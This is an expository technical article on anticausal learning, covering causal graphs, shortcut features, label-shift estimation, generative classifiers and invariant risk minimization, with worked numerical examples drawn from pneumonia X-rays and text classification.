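# Anticausal Learning: Spurious Correlation, Robustness and Fairness When the Label Causes the Features

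## How a label can cause the features

Anticausal learning is machine learning that predicts a cause from its effects. For example, pneumonia causes shadows on a chest X-ray, and software can infer the disease from those shadows. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) contrasted this with causal prediction, where the input is the cause and the model predicts the effect. They found anticausal prediction throughout machine learning, though they granted that it "may seem unnatural". Their example is handwritten digit recognition. A person intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement, and the movement leaves an image. A program that identifies the digit is inferring the person's intention from the image.

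Causal direction matters most when the data change. A hospital may use a model that was trained at another hospital with different patients and scanners, and which of the model's learned patterns still hold depends on what causes what. Some of those patterns are accidents of how the data were collected. A patient's sex or a photograph's background may happen to predict the label in the training data, and a model will then use it. Causal direction affects how such correlations arise, which training methods can stop a model from using them, and whether stopping it makes the model treat groups of people more equally.

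The label, Y, is what the model has to predict. The features, X, are its input, such as pixels or words. The predictor, f, turns X into a guess about Y, often a probability. An environment, E, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. Ordinary training searches for the f with the lowest average loss on example pairs of X and Y, so it uses any statistical association that lowers the loss, whatever the reason for it.

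### Causes and interventions

Two things can be associated without either causing the other. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026), a primer for researchers who study gum disease, opens with an imaginary study in which people with healthy gums own more bookshelves than people with diseased ones. The association holds in large samples, year after year, but giving people bookshelves would not treat gum disease. Social and economic position influences both, since better-off people have room for shelves and money for the dentist. Bookshelf ownership would still be useful in a model built only for prediction, as would a smoker's yellow fingertips.

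In the primer's working definition, a cause is something that changes an outcome when someone perturbs it. Such a perturbation is called an intervention, and the entry *Causal Models* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame another way, which changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob. An intervention on a variable thus changes its effects but not its causes, so it can test which of two variables causes the other. If the writer had intended a 1, the image would have been different, but retouching the image afterwards would not change what the writer had intended.

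### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It is usually called a directed acyclic graph because no chain of arrows may lead back to its own start. Many writers add a double-headed arrow for a common cause that the graph leaves out.

Before anyone looks at data, such a graph shows which variables should be statistically independent. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) describes how to find these independences using paths. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and association can pass along it while it is open. Conditioning on a variable, which means comparing only cases that share its value, can close an open path or open a closed one. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives a rule for each of three basic shapes.

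| Shape | Example | Are the two ends associated? | And after conditioning on the middle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | igniter → flame → cooked meat | Yes | No |
| Fork | bookshelves ← social position → healthy gums | Yes | No |
| Collider | plaque → gum disease ← faulty immune response | No | Yes |

Colliders surprise people because conditioning on one can make its independent causes dependent. Greenland and Pearl give an example. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, independently, and let C = A + B. Knowing A gives no information about B. But among the cases where C = 1, exactly one of them is 1, so A determines B. The gum-disease example works the same way. A patient who has the disease despite very clean teeth probably has an immune problem, even if clean teeth and immune problems are unrelated in the population. Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path between its causes.

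Two variables are independent given a set of others if conditioning on that set leaves no open path between them, a condition called d-separation. An open path allows an association but does not guarantee one, since the influences along two paths can cancel.

Confounding and selection, the two usual sources of misleading association, correspond to shapes in the table. Confounding is an open fork, in which a common cause, such as social position, links two variables that do not affect each other. Selection is unintentional conditioning on a collider. It happens when both variables influence whether a case gets into the dataset, because any analysis then covers only the cases that got in. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the classic example, Berkson's bias, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can be negatively associated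 among hospital patients.

### Tasks that run from effect to cause

Whether a task is causal or anticausal depends on how its data came about. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, offer a rule of thumb for language tasks. Whichever of X and Y existed first is usually the cause, provided that the later one was produced from the earlier one and not from something else. A reviewer has an opinion and then writes the review, so predicting the opinion from the text is anticausal. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise treat the star rating of a film review as a cause of its words. Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get also takes a review as input, but this task is causal because readers vote after reading and the text influences their votes.

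The same task can be causal in one dataset and anticausal in another. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators started with a passage and wrote a question about it, so a model that answers the question predicts the cause from the effect. In Natural Questions, the search query came first and the answer second, so the same task is causal. Jin and colleagues observe that people often pool such datasets without considering this difference.

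Natural language inference is a less obvious case. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the standard datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, the label came before the hypothesis. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) also started from the label. It gave each annotator a context and a target label, and the annotator wrote hypotheses until a model misjudged one or the permitted tries ran out.

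When people write a sentence to fit a given label, the label can affect their choice of words. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without a premise, nothing can entail or contradict the hypothesis, yet the classifier found the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label scores 34% and 35%, respectively. Workers asked to write a contradiction had used words like "nobody" and "never". They had also mentioned cats, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs.

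In language tasks, it is debatable whether the label causes the features. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the question "somewhat vexed", because when an annotator labels a finished text, the text causes the label. When X-rays are labelled for pneumonia, the label clearly causes the features, at least if it records the disease itself.

### Adding an attribute that should not matter

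The troublesome cases involve one more variable, an attribute V that affects the features but should not drive the prediction. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses one example throughout, in which Y is pneumonia, X is the chest X-ray and V is the patient's sex. Pneumonia and sex both affect how the image looks. Neither causes the other, but they may well be correlated in a particular dataset.

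Their graph is Y → X* → X ← V, with a dashed two-headed arrow between Y and V for their non-causal association. X* is the part of the features that V does not affect. The label influences the image only through X*, which could in principle be computed from the image, although nobody knows the formula. Makar and D'Amour find this assumption plausible for pneumonia, whose appearance on an X-ray has little to do with sex, but implausible for heart conditions in an electrocardiogram, where the same disease looks very different in a child and an adult. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example from film reviews. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, then what his name indicates about the rating depends on the genre, and the words can't be cleanly split into rating words and genre words.

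The dashed link can come from a common cause. Veitch and colleagues suggest that fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than horror fans do, so the make-up of the audience creates a correlation between genre and rating. A selection rule can also create the link. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. Horror films in the dataset will then tend to have high ratings, whether or not horror films in general do. Makar and D'Amour deliberately created their link by sampling the X-rays so that women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and men 90% of the healthy ones.

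Inference data don't quite fit this picture, because the assigned label itself prompts the worker to write "never", which amounts to an arrow from Y to the attribute. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) treats these label-generated shortcuts as a separate category from confounded and selected ones.

Whatever its source, a link of this sort is a spurious correlation because it can change from one setting to the next. Eisenstein gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review. Reviewers elsewhere might dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

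The graph's main implication is that X* is independent of V given Y. Among patients who have pneumonia, for example, the stable signs of the disease look the same in women and men. Two paths connect X* with V. The path X* → X ← V is closed because the arrows collide at X. The other path runs from X* back to Y and across the dashed link to V. It is open, so signs of pneumonia are associated with sex in the data as a whole, but conditioning on Y closes it. The independence would still hold with an arrow from Y to V, because the path would then be a fork at Y, which conditioning on Y also closes. The complete image X, however, depends on V even among patients with the same diagnosis, because V has its own arrow into X. Features that reveal V in this way can become a shortcut, which is a feature that a model uses because it reveals the attribute and the attribute predicts the label.

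Label shift is a change in how common each label is while the distribution of features given the label stays the same. For example, a bad winter may bring more pneumonia without changing how the cases look. Schölkopf and colleagues use an older name, prior probability shift. Independence, or demographic parity, means that predictions have the same distribution in every group (f ⊥ V). Separation, or equalized odds, means that predictions have the same distribution in every group among cases with the same true label (f ⊥ V | Y).

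A change in the dashed link alters the distribution of X given Y, so it is not label shift. For example, if pneumonia is as common as before but most pneumonia patients are now men, the typical image of a pneumonia patient has changed.

### A shortcut in numbers

A small example shows how heavily a model can rely on a shortcut. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let X* be a single sign, also 0 or 1, that agrees with Y in 80% of cases. The features also reveal V, which agrees with Y in 90% of the training cases. X* and V are independent given Y, as the graph requires.

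The best possible classifier weighs the evidence by its odds. Observing X* = 1 is four times as likely when Y = 1 as when Y = 0 (0.8 against 0.2). Observing V = 1 is nine times as likely (0.9 against 0.1). Because the signs are independent given Y, the odds multiply and their logarithms add, and because Y is balanced, the starting odds are even and contribute nothing:

ln [P(Y = 1 | X*, V) / P(Y = 0 | X*, V)] = ± ln 4 ± ln 9

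Each term is positive if its sign equals 1 and negative if it equals 0. Because ln 9 (about 2.20) is larger than ln 4 (about 1.39), V always determines whether the total is positive or negative, and X* affects only the classifier's confidence. When the two signs agree, the classifier gives their shared answer a probability of 97%. When they conflict, it gives V's answer a probability of 69%.

Now we move the classifier to an environment where the link is reversed, so that V matches Y in only 10% of cases. Y is still balanced, and X* still matches it 80% of the time.

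| Which signs match the label | Share of training cases | Share where the link is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Both X* and V | 72% | 8% |
| X* only | 8% | 72% |
| V only | 18% | 2% |
| Neither | 2% | 18% |

A classifier that follows V is right in the rows where V matches, so its accuracy is 72 + 18 = 90% in training and 8 + 2 = 10% after the reversal. A classifier that uses only X* is 80% accurate both in training (72 + 8) and after the reversal (8 + 72). The classifier that does best in training also becomes overconfident after the reversal. When both signs agree, its confidence is still 97%, but it is right 31% of the time.

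Of all classifiers given both signs, the one that follows V is the most accurate on the training distribution, so training did not fail, and more data from the same source would not change the result. When V and X* disagree, the most accurate classifier follows V if V agrees with the label in more than 80% of training cases, because the shortcut is then more reliable than the real evidence.

Real text classifiers fail in much the same way. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a model to sort plot descriptions into thrillers and romances, a task they treat as anticausal because the genre shapes the description. They planted shortcuts of all three kinds, trained on two environments where the shortcut varied in strength, and tested on data where they had reversed it. A selected shortcut matched the label in 70% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none in the test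 data. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 79.4% on held-out data like the training data and 20.9% on the reversed data. A classifier that used only the shortcut would have scored about 80% and 0%, so this one had learned something from the plots, but the shortcut usually outweighed it.

Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 14.7% when the label generated the shortcut, a planted token that usually matched the label. It fell less, from 74.0% to 62.2%, when the shortcut was confounded, meaning that the token tracked a hidden common cause instead of the label itself. The confounded token was presumably less predictive of the label to begin with.

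## Features given the label as the stable quantity, 2009 to 2018

Those experiments reversed the link between label and attribute, but early work on causal direction often started from a milder change, label shift. Amos Storkey discussed it in "When Training and Test Sets Are Different", the opening chapter of *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009). Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey with two basic cases: the features cause the label and the inputs change, or the label causes the features and the label rates change. In 2012 they added an assumption that explains both cases and predicts when unlabelled data will help.

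### A mechanism that reveals nothing about its inputs

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the joint distribution of features and label:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

The joint distribution of cause and effect can be factored in either order, but only P(cause)P(effect | cause) follows the causal order. Schölkopf and colleagues call P(effect | cause) the mechanism and assume that neither it nor P(cause) contains information about the other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The cause and the effect are still statistically dependent, because the assumption is only about the two distributions, which nature or people could alter separately.

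Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts. The basic machinery may be much the same across species even though the genomes differ. Jin and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which one person asks questions and a stranger answers them. How the asker chooses questions has nothing to do with how the stranger answers. This assumption is less safe in a classroom, where the asker may know the respondent and adjust the questions.

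The other split, into P(effect) and P(cause | effect), lacks this property. Both terms depend on the mechanism and on the cause's distribution, so a change in the mechanism or in that distribution usually alters both terms. The practical consequences therefore depend on whether the model predicts the effect from the cause or the cause from the effect.

| What is new | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
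| The inputs have a different distribution | Y given X stays the same | Either the label rates or the mechanism changed |
| The labels have a different distribution | Either the inputs or the mechanism changed | X given Y stays the same |
| More unlabelled inputs are available | No help expected | May help |

In the causal column, reviews are the input and "helpful" votes are the label. If the mix of reviews changes, readers still react to any given review as before, so P(Y | X) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A model may still need refitting, because a simple function that fits common reviews well can fit poorly on reviews that used to be rare. Extra reviews without votes improve the estimate of P(X), but P(X) contains no information about how readers vote. Semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, should therefore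 not help.

In the anticausal column, suppose that a bad winter for pneumonia moves the label distribution from P(Y) to P′(Y). Bayes' rule then gives the new prediction:

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / Σ P(X | y) P′(y), summing over the labels y

When label rates change, the right prediction for a given X-ray changes too, even though the X-ray is the same. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a later method that seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, fails for the same reason. If the new label rates are unknown, one can estimate them from new inputs, provided that no two label distributions would produce the same P(X).

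Unlabelled inputs can help for a related reason. P(X) is a mixture of the feature distributions for each label. If it has two clusters, each may well correspond to one class, and a few labelled examples are then enough to match the clusters to the classes.

### Adding two uniform variables

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with X = Y + N, where the label Y is now a number and N is random noise. Y and N are independent and uniform, meaning that each is equally likely to take any value in its range. For example, let Y lie between 0 and 10 and N between −1 and 1.

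Predicting X from Y is easy. The noise averages zero, so the best guess is X = Y, however Y is distributed. Going backwards, an observed X shows that Y lies within 1 of X and also between 0 and 10. All values that meet both conditions are equally likely, so the best guess is the midpoint of what remains:

- For X between −1 and 1, the guess is (X + 1)/2.
- For X between 1 and 9, the guess is X.
- For X between 9 and 11, the guess is (X + 9)/2.

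The line bends twice, and the bends come from the limits on Y and not from the mechanism. If Y instead ranges from 0 to 20, the best guess for X = 10 rises from 9.5 to 10, while the forward rule stays exactly as it was. (The bends disappear when Y and N have equally wide ranges, but the slope is then ½ instead of 1, so the backward rule still depends on how Y is distributed.)

The example also shows how unlabelled data can help. Someone who knows the noise distribution and sees inputs running from −1 to 11 can work out, without any labels, that Y runs from 0 to 10 and therefore where the bends are. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that in anticausal tasks it is generally better to model P(X | Y) first and then obtain P(Y | X) using Bayes' rule.

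### Testing the prediction about unlabelled data

In their paper, they sorted the datasets from published comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary learning by causal direction, without running new experiments. They put a dataset in the "anticausal/confounded" group if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it.

A benchmark chapter in a 2006 book tested eleven semi-supervised methods on eight datasets, with 100 labelled examples. The methods helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets and made no significant difference on the only causal one. However, some of the methods used the test inputs during training, which might improve accuracy whatever the causal direction. Guo and colleagues published a cleaner comparison in 2010, covering 26 datasets and six base classifiers. They used self-training, in which a model labels new examples and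 then learns from them. Self-training significantly reduced errors on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets, but on none of the three causal ones.

For regression, Schölkopf and colleagues used 31 datasets from a 2006 study by Brefeld and colleagues. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and changed it little on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value that a two-sided version of their test can produce. The causal result is weaker evidence because nine datasets might be too few to show a small benefit. Schölkopf and colleagues also did not test the difference between the two groups directly. They judged subjectively which datasets were causal and which were anticausal, although for the regression data they did so before the analysis.

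Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise for language tasks in 2021. They began with an artificial code-breaking task in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added random errors to whichever version they chose as the effect. They measured performance with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a model's output and the correct text from 0 to 100.

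| Cause → effect | Task | BLEU from labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → cipher | Causal | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| English → cipher | Anticausal | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| Cipher → English | Causal | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| Cipher → English | Anticausal | 7.97 | 38.01 |

The difference is very large, but the training method may have contributed to it. Training on the unlabelled examples taught the model to restore corrupted text, and only the anticausal task took corrupted text as input.

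Their survey of published results found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 1.70 points in 50 anticausal results and 0.04 points in 55 causal ones (p = 0.011). The causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so individual studies often found sizeable gains or losses, and causal direction poorly predicts the result of any single study.

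The independence assumption implies the opposite ranking for domain adaptation, where a model trained on plentiful data from one source adjusts to another with few labels. Adaptation should be easier in causal tasks if the mechanism P(Y | X) stays the same across sources. Jin and colleagues found average gains of 5.18 points in 22 causal results and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They warn that selective publication and the amount of research on each task may have exaggerated both patterns. The causal and anticausal results also come largely from different kinds of task, such as parsing and sentiment classification, which differ in many ways besides causal direction.

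### Estimating new label rates without new labels

Under label shift, only P(Y) has to be estimated again. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013) distinguished label shift from cases where P(X | Y) changes, with or without a change in the label rates. For label shift, they gave each label a weight and adjusted the weights until the distribution of the weighted training features matched that of the new unlabelled features. Their method compares features using kernels, which measure similarity between pairs of examples, and its computation time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

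In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) could not run the earlier matching method on more than about 8,000 examples. They proposed matching the outputs of a classifier f instead. Any classifier works, even a biased one, as long as its outputs differ enough between the classes. If P(X | Y) is stable, P(f(X) | Y) is too, because f takes only X as input. The error rates measured in each class at the old hospital therefore still apply at the new one.

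Suppose that a classifier is right 80% of the time in each class on labelled data it was not trained on. It flags 80% of the sick patients and, wrongly, 20% of the healthy ones. At a new hospital, where nobody has labelled anything, it flags 32% of patients. If q is the true rate of disease there, then

0.32 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

q = (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.20

Out of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick. The classifier flags 160 of them and 160 of the 800 healthy patients, 320 in total. The flagged share of 32% overstates the 20% disease rate by more than half because there are so many healthy patients to misclassify.

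The estimate can then be used to correct the classifier. If half of the training patients were sick, sick patients are now 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as common as in training, and healthy ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these ratios as weights on the training examples. If the classifier already gives accurate probabilities for the training population, one can instead multiply its odds of disease by 0.4/1.6 = ¼. An 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes 50%, or even odds.

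With more than two labels, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry for output i and label j is the share of labelled cases with that combination. Let μ be the share of each output in the new data, and let w(y) = P′(y)/P(y) be the weights. Then

C w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ μ

The matrix has no inverse if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart, just as the two-class formula would divide by zero for a classifier that guesses at random. A weak classifier causes trouble well before that point. With n labelled cases, m unlabelled cases and k classes, Lipton and colleagues proved that with high probability

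‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimate, K is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. The error falls with more data of both kinds and rises with large shifts, which make the weights large. When C is nearly singular, the method leaves the training weights unchanged. It also replaces any negative weight with zero.

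Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 epidemiology paper on imperfect screening tests. Others call the two-class version Adjusted Count, and Tasche (2017) showed that it recovers the right rate under label shift when there is no sampling error. *Positive unlabeled data and prior shift estimation* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2026) extended label-shift estimation to training data with confirmed positives and a general sample but no confirmed negatives.

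In tests on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues' estimates became accurate faster than the kernel method's as the dataset grew. Reweighting also improved classifiers on digits and photographs of objects. However, they created every shift by resampling images according to their labels, which guarantees that P(X | Y) stays the same. The experiments therefore test the arithmetic but don't measure how often real hospitals satisfy the assumption.

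### When the attribute's link changes too

The assumption that the distribution of features given the label is stable fails across hospitals that differ in the link between Y and V. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that it also fails whenever a hidden variable affects both the features and the label.

Suppose that the classifier above relies partly on V. It is right in 90% of the cases where V matches the label and in 40% of the cases where V does not. V matches in 80% of the training cases in each class, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%, as before. At the new hospital the true disease rate is again 20%, but V matches the label only half of the time. Accuracy in each class falls to 65%, and the classifier flags

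0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 41%

The correction still uses the old error rates, so it returns (0.41 − 0.2)/0.6 = 35%. If V matched in only 20% of cases, the classifier would be right half the time in each class. It would then flag 50% of patients however many were sick, and the correction would always return 50%.

A disease rate of 35% with an unchanged link would also make the classifier flag 41% of patients, so we can't tell from the flagged share which explanation is right. Tasche (2023) points out more generally that even the full distribution of new features is not enough without further assumptions, because different joint distributions of features and labels can produce it. Researchers often choose those assumptions by deciding on the causal direction.

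The features sometimes show that something other than the label rate has changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training features with the estimated weights and checking whether they match the new features. In the earlier example with one stable sign and one shortcut, the two signs agreed in 74% of training cases. A new label rate would leave that figure at 74%, but reversing the shortcut's link to the label would lower it to 26%, which a comparison of the inputs would reveal.

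If the hospital records V, the correction can work within each group. Under the graph, the distribution of X given both Y and V survives a change in the link between them. Among patients with V = 1, the classifier flags 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy. Among those with V = 0, it flags 40% and 10%. At the new hospital it flags 66% of the V = 1 group and 16% of the V = 0 group:

V = 1: (0.66 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 20%

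V = 0: (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.30 = 20%

Both estimates are correct, but they are less reliable than a single estimate would be. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.6 doubles the effect of any error in the flagged share, and each group has fewer patients.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds on the same difference between groups. A shortcut exists because the disease is much more common in one group than in another, which makes the classifier overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. The paper uses the example of a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with patients grouped by whether a chest drain is visible. It proposes calibrating predictions by group as if the disease were equally common in each. This requires knowing what the shortcut is, but not access to the pretrained network that processes the images.

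*Domain adaptation with conditional transferable components* (Gong and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding parts of the input whose distribution given Y stays the same while P(X | Y) as a whole changes. Those parts correspond to X* in the graph.

### Modelling how the label produces the features

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, propose learning the mechanism that produces the features. They argue that ordinary classifiers try to invert this mechanism in one step, and that the independence assumption gives no reason to trust the result outside the training distribution. A simple process can be hard to invert. Multiplying two primes is easy, for example, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a large product. They think anticausal learning often works anyway because the training data cover the cases that matter and because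 a label contains much less information than the full cause, so a classifier can recognize a handwritten 7 without reconstructing the writer's brain state.

Their alternative is to take a model that computes the effect of any cause and try possible causes until one reproduces the observed input. A program could classify a photograph of a cat by rendering a library of 3D objects from every angle until an image matched, then returning that object's name. If the list of causes is finite and the model is exact and deterministic, the search either finds a cause or proves that there is none. Using an ordinary classifier to choose which causes to try first could speed up the search.

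Kilbertus and colleagues say that such a system "cannot be fooled" by the tiny alterations that mislead image classifiers. That holds only if causes with different labels never produce the same input, but a hasty pen stroke could come from someone writing a 1 or a 7. Exact causal models are also rare outside physics. Physicists do work this way, for example when they estimate the masses of two merging black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of settings and comparing them with the recorded signal.

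A generative classifier is similar to this search but takes less computation. It learns P(X | Y) from data, computes how probable the input is under each label, and combines the results with the label rates using Bayes' rule. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns P(Y | X) directly. Generative classifiers date back to the 1930s, but for most of their history, models of P(X | Y) were too crude for photographs or long texts.

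Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a picture given its label. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and chose the label under which the model predicted the noise most accurately. For text, they trained a small language model with the label as the first token, then chose the label that made the text most probable.

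The experiments used five benchmarks. Waterbirds has birds on misleading backgrounds, in CelebA hair colour correlates with gender, and CivilComments has toxic comments that mention demographic groups. Camelyon17 tests tissue slides from a new hospital, and FMoW tests satellite images from later years and different regions. Every model was trained from scratch and tuned without knowledge of the shortcut. The figures below are accuracies in percent, and "shifted" means accuracy on the worst-performing group, the new source or, for FMoW, both.

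| Benchmark | ERM, ordinary data | ERM, shifted | Best other discriminative method, shifted | Generative, ordinary data | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

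The generative classifier has the best shifted accuracy in every row, but the margins vary widely. On CelebA it beats the next-best method by half a point. On CivilComments it gains 8.1 points over ERM on the worst group but loses 10.8 points on ordinary data. Nothing was pretrained, so the table does not show how it would compare with classifiers built on large pretrained models.

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest image classifier 26 million, so size could have explained the difference in their results. But larger image classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues held the architecture fixed and changed only what the model learned to predict. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model predicted the label from the text, 35.4% when it also learned to predict the text but without being given the label first, and 61.4% when it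 predicted the text given the label. The improvement therefore came from learning how the text depends on the label rather than from learning about language in general.

Their explanation is that a discriminative model stops learning from an example once it can use a shortcut to classify it confidently. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation. The training signal from majority examples soon faded in the discriminative model but persisted in the generative one, which always has more of the text left to model.

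The independence of mechanisms cannot explain the result, because in benchmarks such as Waterbirds the link between Y and V changes, and P(X | Y) changes with it. Even a perfect model of P(X | Y) does not remove a shortcut. The earlier calculation that gave ± ln 4 ± ln 9 was a generative classifier, since it multiplied the likelihoods of the two signs under each label, and its predictions followed V. Any advantage must therefore come from differences in what the two kinds of model learn from limited data.

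Li and colleagues used simulated data to compare linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. One core feature equalled the label, +1 or −1, plus a little noise. A shortcut feature matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 further features were pure noise. When the core feature's noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, small enough for that feature alone to separate the classes, the generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands.

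When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. It favours the features that track the label most consistently, so it avoids a shortcut only if the real evidence is more consistent than the shortcut. A diffusion classifier also has to run its network many times for every possible label, and they describe the computation required as "currently impractically high".

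## Invariant risk minimization and its reliance on causes of the label, 2019 to 2021

Generative classifiers model how a label produces its effects. Another line of work looked for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and its founders expected those features to be causes of the label. This expectation fits anticausal tasks poorly, because in them the label causes the features.

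### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used the fact that in a causal model, the distribution of the label given all of its direct causes stays the same when an experimenter changes anything except the label itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the features on data from several environments. A subset passes if the label given that subset appears to have the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes should pass, but other subsets may pass too, so the method keeps only the features that appear in every passing subset. With high probability, everything it keeps is a real cause. The user doesn't need to know what differed between the environments, as long as nothing acted on the label directly.

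In an anticausal task, the method returns no features if the label's distribution is the same in every environment. None of the features causes the label, so the empty subset passes, and no feature belongs to that subset. The result is correct about what causes the label, but it doesn't help predict the label.

The method is also limited because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and because the features must be meaningful variables, which single pixels are not. Invariant risk minimization was an attempt to overcome both limits.

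### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the predictor f into two steps. A representation φ turns the features into a summary, and a classifier w turns the summary into a prediction. The result is invariant if the same w is optimal in every environment, meaning that no other classifier given the same summary would have a lower risk in any of them. IRM searches for the pair with the lowest total risk that meets this condition:

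minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ), where w also minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) for the given φ in every training environment e

Here Rᵉ is the risk in environment e. For the usual losses, the condition means that cases with the same summary have the same average label in every environment. With a label of 0 or 1, that amounts to Y ⊥ E | φ(X).

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first gives an example in which the label Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

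| Features used | Best weights | When σ² = 10 | When σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, has the same weight in both environments. Ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on the effect, X₂, because it predicts Y much more precisely than X₁ does.

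How badly this can go wrong depends on which new environments are possible. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that keeps the causal graph free of loops, does not change the mean of Y given its direct causes, and keeps the variance of Y given those causes within a finite range. An allowed environment could therefore set X₂ to a million in every case. They state that a predictor is invariant across all these environments if and only if it uses only the label's direct causes, and that this is also the condition for the lowest worst-case risk.

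### When every feature is an effect

When all the features are effects of the label, as in a chest X-ray, the model has no direct causes to predict from, so the only invariant predictor is a constant. If half of the patients have pneumonia, that predictor gives every patient a 50% probability of having it.

This is because the allowed interventions may replace P(X | Y), the process that produces the features, with any other. In one allowed environment pneumonia leaves no trace on the X-ray, and in another sick patients have the images that healthy patients used to have. No way of reading the X-ray works in both. Yet the same rules forbid label shift. Y has no direct causes to condition on, so under the second rule the average of Y itself must stay the same. For a label of 0 or 1, that average is the label rate, which is the quantity that most often changes in an anticausal task.

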